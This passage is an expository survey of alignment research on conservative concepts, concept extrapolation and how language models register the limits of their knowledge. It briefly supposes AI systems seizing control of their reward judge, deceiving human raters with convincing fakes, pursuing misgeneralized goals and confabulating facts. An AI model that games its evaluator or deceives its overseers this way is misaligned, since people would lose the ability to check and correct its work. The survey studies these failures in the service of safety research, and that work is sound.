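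Taylor and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. The simplest concept may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap and easy to produce. The narrowest includes only the 10,000 originals, which the system can't copy exactly, so it might report that it can't make any screwdrivers. They want it to make a fairly average one. To explain why it might not, they quote Stuart Russell's point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values.

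Arbital's burrito problem is a version with higher stakes. An AI system sees five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. Nothing in the ten examples rules out poison. A designer could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as a bad example, but the system might then learn to avoid only botulinum and still use ricin or a radioactive isotope. The designer hopes that a narrow concept will remove the need for a complete list of poisons, because none of the five original burritos contained poison.

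### The burrito and the picture of it

A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so a narrow concept of burrito pictures would not rule out the poisoned one. Arbital's proposal is to draw the concept's boundary around whatever the system understands to have caused the pictures.

Taylor and colleagues discuss how a system might do this for a sandwich. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. A sandwich satisfies all three, but so does a photograph in front of the camera, a rock on the scale and a trick that gets the person to press the button. They suggest taking a state of the world G in which there is certainly a sandwich, and scoring any other state S by how close it is to G:

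U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

where φ summarises a state in a small number of features. The system would choose features that help to predict what it will observe next. If it moved the camera, the photograph would turn out to be flat, so φ should separate the real sandwich from the fake.

This fails if the system connects its own sensors to a simulation so complete that no later observation could expose it. Taylor and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring features that change slowly. Just before it enters the simulation, the system can still look around and see that there is no sandwich. That state is therefore far from G, and a slowly changing φ could not jump from there to G in one step. They leave the idea for others to formalise and test.

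### Ordinary plans

Arbital applies the same principle to plans. A conservative planner prefers steps that resemble those in plans people have already approved, or the way people usually do the task. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble one. If it had watched people walk around in a video game and then had to get a character to move a box, it would make the character walk even if the character could fly.

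When a task can only be done with an unusual step, the system could flag that step for a person to check. This could be a backup when another safeguard fails. Suppose a rule meant to limit side effects has a loophole that allows the system to turn everything within reach into pink cars. Taking stars apart for materials would still be unusual, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically.

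Keeping a concept narrow doesn't make a bad goal good. If a system's goal is to produce smiles, a simple concept of a smile might lead it to fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. A conservative concept might limit it to smiles on real people who feel pleasure, but according to the Arbital article, the system could then produce those smiles with heroin, since heroin already exists. The article presents this as closer to the intended goal, but not as a solution.

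### Whether this is a new idea

A commenter on the article describes the proposal as an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity.

But this formula doesn't give a narrow concept in the article's own example, because it penalises only mistakes on the training data. "Odd" classifies all seven numbers correctly, so the factor of 100 multiplies zero, and the complexity term favours "odd" over every narrower rule. A defence of the proposal in the same discussion makes the similar point that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the user doesn't know about, so the system may lack the information to work out what the user meant.

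A penalty on the size of the concept would work better. When new classes may appear, the penalty could be based on the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any known class. This resembles Scheirer and colleagues' open space risk, but it doesn't require defining what counts as "far" from the training data. The classifier may reject a few odd training examples to keep its classes small, until enough similar ones arrive to justify a larger class.

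The share of possible images that a classifier assigns to a class is hard to measure. If a classifier looks at one grey pixel with 256 possible values and labels 50 of them "dog", the share is 50/256, or about 20%. But a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^1888 possible versions, too many to count. One suggestion is to compress images into a few features and search only for the outer surface of each class, since nearly all of a high-dimensional volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost tenth of a ball's radius contains more than 99.99% of its volume. The computation needed for the search still grows exponentially with the number of features, and the compression must not give unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones. Many distance-based detectors fail because of this overlap.

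The same commenter suspects that anything else in the idea amounts to detecting ambiguity, as in KWIK learning. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases. In the number game, if the system considers all four rules, only the original four numbers are unambiguous. If it leaves out "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", the unambiguous cases are the seven primes from 3 to 19. So the designer still determines how narrow the concept is by choosing which rules the system considers. Taylor and colleagues aren't sure there is a natural category of concepts between the simplest and the smallest.

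Still, a system that makes something, such as a burrito, has an advantage over a KWIK learner, which has to respond to whatever input an adversary picks. The system can choose what to make and needs only one case that clearly fits the concept, so a very narrow concept may not hinder it much.

### Leaving the caution to the learner

Paul Christiano (2016) argued on Arbital that a system should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, rather than whatever is most burrito-like. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that all filled tortillas count and a 30% chance that only those of ordinary size do. A giant burrito has a 70% chance of counting as a burrito, and an ordinary one is certain to count, so the system makes an ordinary one without a special rule about narrowness.

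Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that this would always work. If the good examples are fresh burritos and the bad ones are stale, the system may push freshness to a strange extreme, unless one of the meanings it considers allows for a burrito being too fresh. Or it may learn how people judge burritos, and make a weird object that looks completely convincing to them.

In another comment, Christiano (2016) considers the project hopeless if the designer is just hoping that the system generalises "burrito" as intended. If a judge can really determine whether something is a burrito, he sees no need for special work on conservative concepts, because a system able to learn "definitely a burrito" could use that concept to earn a high reward. Ordinary training should therefore lead the system to learn it.

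Yudkowsky asked whether such a judge could exist, since the system might seize control of the rating or use a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano thought that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the maker. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the maker did, which raises total computation by only half. He called finding a strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can build the judge, and conservative concepts are most useful if nobody can.

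### Loopholes in a narrow concept

A narrow concept may still include a few dangerous things, and a powerful system searching for the cheapest or fastest option might find them. Arbital itself raises this worry, saying that if designers rely on conservatism to prevent disasters, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes.

Taylor and colleagues note that when a system searches for the input that an image classifier most confidently rates as positive, it tends to find strange edge cases. Developers can label many of these and train the classifier on them, but the classifier will usually have others. Taylor and colleagues also consider training one network to make objects and another to tell them apart from real examples. This may be too strict, because the second network might reject every screwdriver the first one makes if the first doesn't have exactly the right shade of paint.

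Arbital suggests two further defences. People could check unusual steps before the system takes them, though they may not understand what they are checking. Or the definition could treat a case as unusual if it is the only one inside the boundary with a special property the search was looking for. A burrito would then count as unusual if it were the only one inside the boundary that cost almost nothing. The article warns of a circularity, since any event that a system plans is special in that the system planned it.

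### When old examples stop applying

No concept can be narrow in every respect. Every burrito in the training data was made before today, so a system that treated the date as a relevant feature would not recognize any burrito made tomorrow. Somebody has to decide which features may vary beyond the range found in the training data.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, thinks that a system should learn to handle cases where the features behind a goal or concept break down. In an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls this breakdown "model splintering" and calls carrying the concept across it "concept extrapolation". A car in a new colour is an easy case. Changes in physics are harder. Energy has a clear successor in relativity, but the everyday idea of temperature has at least two: the physical quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. *Concept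 Extrapolation* (2023) argues that AI systems face such changes almost constantly, that this is why their performance degrades in use, and that they must keep learning after deployment.

Armstrong has a toy formalism for this. A model of the world consists of a set of features, the environments in which the model is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A refined model can tell apart situations that the old one treated as the same. The ideal gas law, for instance, relates pressure, volume and temperature in the same way for every gas, while a refined law also depends on which gas it is. Let q be the map that turns each refined description e back into an old one, and let R be the system's goal in the old model, written as a score. A new score R* extends R if

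R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every case the old model covered. The goal splinters if it has two natural extensions that disagree about new cases.

Suppose a system learns from pictures of smiling faces captioned "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces captioned "SAD". Score the face as 1 if it smiles and the caption as 1 if it reads "HAPPY". The rule

α × face + (1 − α) × caption

then gives 1 for every happy training picture and 0 for every sad one, whatever α is. For a smiling face captioned "SAD" it gives α, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

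A system can miss this ambiguity if it learns about the change in two steps. Suppose it detects only captions when it first moves to new pictures. The caption rule extends without difficulty, and the system has already adopted it by the time it starts detecting faces. To avoid this, it needs to compare the new features with the original training pictures, which fit both rules. The formalism defines "natural" only loosely, because it doesn't specify how simple an extension must be or how closely it must match the old goal. Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism might be useful only as a thinking tool.

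### Finding the candidates

Armstrong thinks finding a good extension is harder than choosing among the candidates. If a system is choosing between "make videos of happy people" and "make people happy", he thinks most of the problem is already solved.

Unlabelled data can help narrow down which features a classifier might be using. For example, a classifier might be trained on pictures of either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. People see two features that distinguish the pictures, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve and line would also distinguish them. If the system then sees many pictures of a 0 above a 1, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, while the left and right halves of each digit still match.

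Aligned AI turned the captioned faces into a test of whether a method can learn both the face rule and the caption rule. DivDis, the many-headed network from Lee and colleagues, does best when the face and caption conflict in about half of the unlabelled pictures. Aligned AI's own method got more than 90% right on both rules when they conflicted in only 10% of the pictures.

The main experiment with an agent uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, they often ran past it to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied a method called ACE. Their agent explored 50 new levels without receiving any reward, compared them with its training data and produced two candidate goals: reach the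 right-hand end, or get the coin. One version pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at a picture representing each goal and chose the coin. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always heads right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
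| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by passing it. The standard agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The agent with the chosen goal did 16.2 points better and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that it was pursuing the coin. But it also had extra training on the new levels, and the results cover only one game. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it arrived at those two candidates.

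A simpler solution for this game is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to seek the coin anywhere if it appeared at random within the last 20% of each training level. This works when the designer knows in advance which feature to vary, whereas concept extrapolation is meant for cases where the designer doesn't.

### Choosing among them

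Armstrong considers asking a person to choose only a stopgap for current systems. Another option is to combine the candidate goals cautiously, such as by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 9 on each of two goals and another scores 80 and 1. Adding the scores favours the second plan, 81 to 18. Adding the logarithms ranks plans by the product of their scores, which narrowly favours the first, 81 to 80. A plan that nearly abandons one goal therefore has to do extremely well on the other to be chosen.

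This doesn't work when the candidates are opposites. Armstrong's interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so each day is new in that respect. Everything the person has done so far fits with always wanting a high balance, but it also fits with wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, no plan can satisfy both.

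Armstrong replied that a system can ignore arbitrary reversals because they are more complicated, each has equally arbitrary alternatives that point in other directions, and people's values don't generally work that way. He called the cautious mixture a placeholder, not a complete method. His reply is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of what people care about, which the examples of someone's bank balance don't provide.

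Some guarantees are possible if the designer assumes enough about how features combine. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves one for attributes that can each be present or absent. Suppose there are 20 attributes, and the log-probability of a concept is, apart from a normalising term, a sum of contributions from single attributes and pairs. If two models of this kind are equivalent on the 211 combinations with at most two attributes present, they are equivalent on all 1,048,576. This guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that only single attributes and pairs contribute. If the attributes were medicines, that assumption would rule out a danger that arises only when a patient takes three of them together.

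### Whether a safe boundary could keep extending itself

It would be more useful to have a guarantee that came from easy examples alone. Automated ontology identification is the name of a hypothetical method that would provide one. A model called the predictor forecasts what a plan will lead to, and a second program, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer a question such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can answer the question for simple plans, and these form an easy set of labelled cases. The reporter has to meet two conditions:

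- It is conservative: it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It is helpful: it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Either condition is trivial without the other. A reporter that always answers "no" is conservative, and one that always answers "yes" is helpful as long as at least one "yes" outside the easy set is right. But together they seem to allow the boundary to grow without limit:

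1. Train a reporter on the easy set. Every "yes" it gives outside that set is correct, because it is conservative.
2. Add those cases to the easy set as new labelled examples.
3. Train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set.
4. Answer "yes" whenever any reporter so far does. None of them ever gives a false "yes", so the collection doesn't either.

If a suitable predictor can always be found while any cases remain outside the easy set, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly. Nobody has shown that it would get that far, since each round might add less than the one before.

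The argument's proponents found no contradiction in it, but they thought the result was too good to be true. They give the example of an operation that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Its organs would all work, but it would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would not harm it, and a mirror-image diamond is still a good diamond. A system would need to know what people value in a dog, whether it extended "healthy" correctly to the mirror-image dog or knew to stop and ask. The training data contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it's unclear where the system would get that knowledge.

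This is an argument from implausibility, and its proponents say that they have no formal proof of impossibility. Critics replied that the method was supposed to cover only questions with clear answers, so cases where "healthy" becomes ambiguous should have been excluded from the start. They also pointed out that the assumption about predictors becomes stronger as the range of cases grows, so a surprising conclusion is to be expected. Another suggestion was that the process might stop on its own at a limited set, such as the logical consequences of the training cases. A planner could still use that set by choosing plans whose results were clearly inside it.

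The proponents suspect that their argument would also work with a weaker safety condition. Repeating the process would then be risky, because each round relies on the previous round's answers being true. If each round had an independent 1% chance of accepting a false "yes", the chance of completing 100 rounds without accepting one would be only about 37%. Once a false "yes" was accepted, every later reporter would train on it.

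## What language models register about their own knowledge

Most of the proposals so far mark the limits of a system's knowledge by adding something, such as a detector, a set of rival rules or a narrower definition. A large language model may already have much of what it needs. It can predict text about people more easily if it registers which names it has learned something about, so ordinary training could leave it with an internal signal that separates facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. On this view, a model that invents someone's birthday has the signal but doesn't act on it, and developers could fix the problem by connecting the signal to what the model writes.

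Evidence besides successful probes supports this view. Language models can often judge their own answers, and their answers vary more when they are guessing. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations that respond to unfamiliar names. Changing those activations could make the model either refuse to answer or invent an answer.

### Asking a model about its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Nearly all of them had learned only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' confidence in an answer closely matched how often it was correct. They did much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest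 model chose too rarely. To reject every other option, a model has to judge each one on its own rather than just compare them.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues used two estimates:

- P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is right. The model writes an answer, then sees the question and the answer again with the options "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "True".
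- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The model estimates it from the question alone, before proposing an answer.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall. On tasks with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

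P(IK) requires training. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained it to predict these labels. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864.

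A high P(IK) predicts that a model will answer correctly, which it can sometimes do without knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite number is one that can be divided evenly by a whole number other than 1 and itself. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, even if it didn't know what "composite" means.

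### Comparing several answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a general method on the kind of variation that gave away DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday. They call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model might give a different one if asked again. Their method has three steps:

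1. Ask the model the same question several times. Most of their experiments used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model can judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), and calculate the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

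A simpler version, which works about as well, takes P(c) to be the share of the answers that fall into group c. Here are four invented cases, with entropy in bits:

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | "Paris" 5 times, "It's Paris" 3 times, "France's capital is Paris" twice | 1.49 | 0 |
| The target of the drug sotorasib | "KRAS G12C" (correct) 6 times, "KRAS G12D" 4 times | 0.97 | 0.97 |
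| An obscure person's birthday | Ten different dates | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| A question about a popular myth | The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, an ordinary entropy calculation would count differences in wording as doubt about the answer. The last case shows that the method can't detect a falsehood the model learned from its training data, because the model will repeat it consistently, much as an ensemble of tank networks that all relied on brightness would agree.

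Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe on the model's activations. These averages count every kind of error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't catch. Many of the models' errors must therefore have been arbitrary. The grouping step can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers into separate groups and wrongly classified them as a confabulation.

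### Mapping what five models lack

Aijaz and colleagues mapped models' knowledge on a much larger scale. They collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and had a language model they were not testing write one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. Five open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, answered every question eight times. A fact counts as known to a model if at least six of the eight answers are right, weak if two to five are, and unknown if at most one is.

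Every model lacked most of the facts, from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, every model lacked at least 58%. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model had nearly twice as many of the facts as the 12-billion-parameter one, but still lacked at least 80% in each language.

Probes that read a model's activations before it answered separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Neither the length of the question nor the popularity of the fact separated them well alone, since each scored at most 0.60. However, the test was easy because the unknown facts were ones that the model had got wrong all eight times, and the test left out weak facts. Weak facts are also hard to label consistently. When one model answered a sample of the questions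 eight more times, 98.9% of its unknown facts kept their label, but only 59.6% of its weak ones did.

The models probably hadn't learned many more of these facts than they showed, because for between 91% and 98% of the unknown facts they gave no right answer in eight attempts. They may still have known many more, since each question was worded only one way in each language.

#### Shared gaps

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports that models from different developers overlap more in the facts they don't know than in the facts they know. Their overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one), was between 0.75 and 0.91 for unknown facts and between 0.16 and 0.61 for known ones.

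Much of this difference comes from the sizes of the sets. Suppose two models each lack 90% of the facts, independently of each other. Both would lack 81% of the facts and at least one would lack 99%, so their unknown sets would have an overlap of 0.82. Both would know 1% and at least one would know 19%, so their known sets would have an overlap of only 0.05. In the Arabic data, the overlap of known facts was 5 to 12 times what chance would produce, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown facts, so relative to chance the models were more alike in what they knew than in what they didn't.

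Aijaz and colleagues report these comparisons themselves, but argue that the raw overlap is what matters in practice, because a developer who has mapped one model's gaps can use the map to predict another's. When one model's map marked a fact as unknown, the second model also lacked it 76% to 99% of the time. These predictions were 4 to 22 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the second model lacked every fact.

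#### Saying so, and thinking longer

The models rarely admitted ignorance in English, and in Arabic the rate varied greatly. The table shows the share of unknown facts for which a model expressed doubt in at least one of its eight answers, so someone who asked only once would see doubt less often.

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
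| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

The probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.92, so the signal was available in a model that almost never expressed doubt in English. This is the study's best evidence that models fail to act on what they register.

Some models also reason at length before they answer. On unknown facts, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) came before a wrong answer. The figure would be at least 87.5% even if all answers took equally long, because at most one in eight answers about an unknown fact is right. The amount of reasoning is more informative, since two of the three reasoning models used about twice as many tokens on unknown facts as on known ones. Gemma-4-12B, for example, averaged 1,062 tokens on unknown Arabic facts and 561 on known ones. Something in these models responds to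 missing knowledge, but they usually reason for longer and still answer wrongly.

Extra reasoning helped a little. Raising gpt-oss-120B's effort setting from low to high lengthened its reasoning from 73 tokens to 1,420 on average and increased the share of Arabic facts it knew from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English the share rose by less than two percentage points.

They also simulated a filter that lets a model answer only inside the boundary. When asked directly in Arabic, Gemma-4-12B was right 8.5% of the time and confidently wrong 90.3% of the time. With the filter, it was right 6.9% of the time, wrong 1.6% of the time, and abstained the rest of the time. But the filter let the model answer only if a separate trial answer was correct, which a deployed system couldn't check because it has no answer key. The result therefore shows the benefit of a nearly perfect boundary detector. A system that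 relied on the probe would do less well, and the researchers did not test one.

### Features that respond to familiar names

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and with Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

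x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction, b is a constant, and most of the strengths a are zero for any given input. A direction often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each direction by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones, so a direction active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The directions that scored best across all four kinds of name were in the middle layers of the network. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another is active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

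To test what these directions do, the researchers added a multiple of one to the activations:

new x = x + αd.

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to make up facts about a player who doesn't exist. These additions were large, about twice the normal size of the activations, so they might have produced effects that don't occur in ordinary use. When the researchers instead stopped the model from writing anything in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on that direction. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

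Part of the mechanism lies in the model's attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Some heads retrieve facts about a name and carry them to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduces their attention to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the version of the model trained only to predict text, so the refusals learned in later training seem to use a signal that already existed.

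Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. A "can't answer" path is active by default, and a signal that the model has recognised something known switches it off. This resembles a conservative concept, because the model declines unless it recognises the subject.

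The signal can fail when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact being asked for. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about a scientist without learning the title of any of the scientist's papers. If the name alone switches off the "can't answer" path, the model may make up a title. Such inventions are especially likely to mislead because the model may answer other questions about the same person correctly.

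### How a model comes to answer anyway

Nguyen and a group based mostly at RMIT University in Australia examined the decision itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, use the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token just before it starts to reply. Some tokens would begin an admission such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and they treat all the others as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for an input x is

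Δ(x) = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token).

The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining if Δ is negative. For one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 in Qwen 3.5 4B, meaning the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model went on to write.

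They tested ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The unanswerable questions have no definite answer, ask about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or need several documents, one of which is missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still pointed towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

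#### Locating the components

The margin can be split up because each part of the network adds its output to a running total:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + …,

where each v is the contribution of one attention head or one of the processing layers between them, and κ covers the few remaining terms. If the early parts add 5 and the later ones subtract 2, the margin is 3 and the model answers.

To find out which parts matter, the researchers gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They then adjusted the gates in three stages:

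1. Set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, add pressure to open every gate. Parts whose gates stay closed count as abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the first settings, add pressure to close every gate. Parts whose gates stay open count as commitment-promoting.

Most gates followed the pressure. Those that resisted it belonged to between 2% and 12% of the parts, depending on the model, and Nguyen and colleagues call these parts the commit-abstain circuit. The parts that promote commitment tend to come earlier. The margin in favour of answering grew over roughly the first 80% of the network, whether the model ended up abstaining or answering wrongly. When the model abstained, the margin dropped sharply only after that point. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction comes late and is often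 too weak.

Some of Nguyen and colleagues' own results don't fit this account well. Removing the commitment-promoting parts should make a model abstain more, but 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The researchers explain that these parts also carry much of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of question. That is plausible, but it means "commitment-promoting" describes only some of what these parts do.

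The models also made the opposite mistake about as often, leaning towards abstaining on 32% of the questions they could have answered. Strengthening the abstention-promoting parts lowered the rate of wrongly answering from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of wrongly abstaining to 41.5%. A developer could make much the same trade by moving a threshold. The models' difficulty in telling which questions they could answer was therefore at least as much of a problem as a bias towards answering.

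#### Using the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues had more success sharpening the signal. They trained a small network to use the separate contributions of the circuit's parts to predict whether a question was answerable. The network was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than when using the margin, and cut wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. The table shows how well this and other methods separated answerable from unanswerable questions, averaged over the ten models.

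| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| Same number of parts from outside the circuit | 0.76 |
| The margin alone | 0.78 |
| HaMI, a detector that uses all of a layer's activations | 0.84 |
| The circuit's parts | 0.86 |

The circuit's parts clearly hold more information than randomly chosen ones, and the model loses some of that information when it adds everything into a single margin. But HaMI did nearly as well without using the circuit, so a developer who only wanted a good detector might not need to find the circuit.

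Semantic entropy did little better than chance at detecting unanswerable questions in this test, although it had worked well for Farquhar and colleagues, who used it to predict wrong answers. It can miss an unanswerable question because a model can give the same mistaken answer every time. The circuit may have the reverse problem and miss answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know. The questions in this test were all defective or lacked a necessary document, whereas DeepSeek-V3's birthday question was answerable. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the circuit responds to a missing fact of that kind.

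### A model without training in honesty

Commercial chatbots are trained to admit ignorance in some cases, so it is hard to tell what they would do without that training. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model (318 million parameters) from scratch, only to predict text in Classical Chinese, the written language of Chinese histories, philosophy and poetry until the early twentieth century.

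They measured how surprising the model found each of a set of historical statements. The measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, where the model gives each token a probability p based on what came before, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p).

A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 30 equally likely tokens. There were 92 statements of each kind:

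| Kind of statement | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Real events | 31.3 |
| Invented events | 74.7 |
| Real events with an invented detail | 132.8 |

An example of the third kind pairs a real event, the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination, with an invented one, his presenting the art of flying. Complete statements about the real events appeared at most once in the training text, so the model had not simply memorised them.

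The model's writing did not reflect this difference. Given an invented report that the envoy Zhang Qian had brought the art of flying back from India, it continued "The Emperor was greatly pleased" and described his reward. It used expressions of doubt in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Classical texts often have a minister say "This foolish minister does not know" before giving a confident reply, and the model seems to have learned the phrase as a courtesy for familiar questions. The difference between the two rates is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues compared seven stages of a single training run, which are not independent.

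Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on seven English and Japanese models with up to 1.56 billion parameters. All but the two smallest Japanese models assigned higher probability to real history than to invented history, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that predicting text does not by itself teach a model to admit ignorance. That holds for what models of this size write spontaneously. But Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was also trained only to predict text, and it could rate its own answers fairly well when the prompt included examples of such ratings.

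Perplexity would also be a poor way to detect the limits of a model's knowledge. In another test, ordinary Classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229, about three times that of the invented events. A threshold low enough to flag the invented events would also flag most of the ordinary Classical Chinese text. Some of the invented details were as fantastic as flying, so part of the increase in perplexity may reflect implausibility rather than a missing fact.

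### Knowledge or familiarity

All of these signals could track something simpler than knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to predict whether it knows an answer could instead be learning how hard questions are in general. *Knowing Without Naming*, in which other models' failures were a successful predictor, supports this suspicion. The overlap in Aijaz and colleagues' maps also supports it, since a probe could do well on one model just by recognising facts that nearly every model lacks.

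There is some evidence that P(IK) measures more than the difficulty of a question. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, and each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. They also found that P(IK) rose when they placed a document containing the answer before a trivia question, and that it responded sensibly to good and bad hints for mathematical problems. The document gave the model what it needed to answer without making the question easier in general, so a measure of difficulty alone would not have risen.

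A stricter test would use only facts that one model knows and another of similar ability lacks, so that general difficulty could not explain a probe's success. Aijaz and colleagues' maps contain many such facts, but the researchers did not test their probes on them separately. It would also help to compare different questions about the same name. Ferrando and colleagues' directions respond at the name, so they can't distinguish a question about a famous player's team from one about the player's grandmother. The same researchers found another direction, active just before the answer begins, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active in text about undisclosed facts and unknown causes. This direction is closer to a signal of missing knowledge, but it is much less accurate than the probes that separate known from unknown facts.

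### Larger models and new topics

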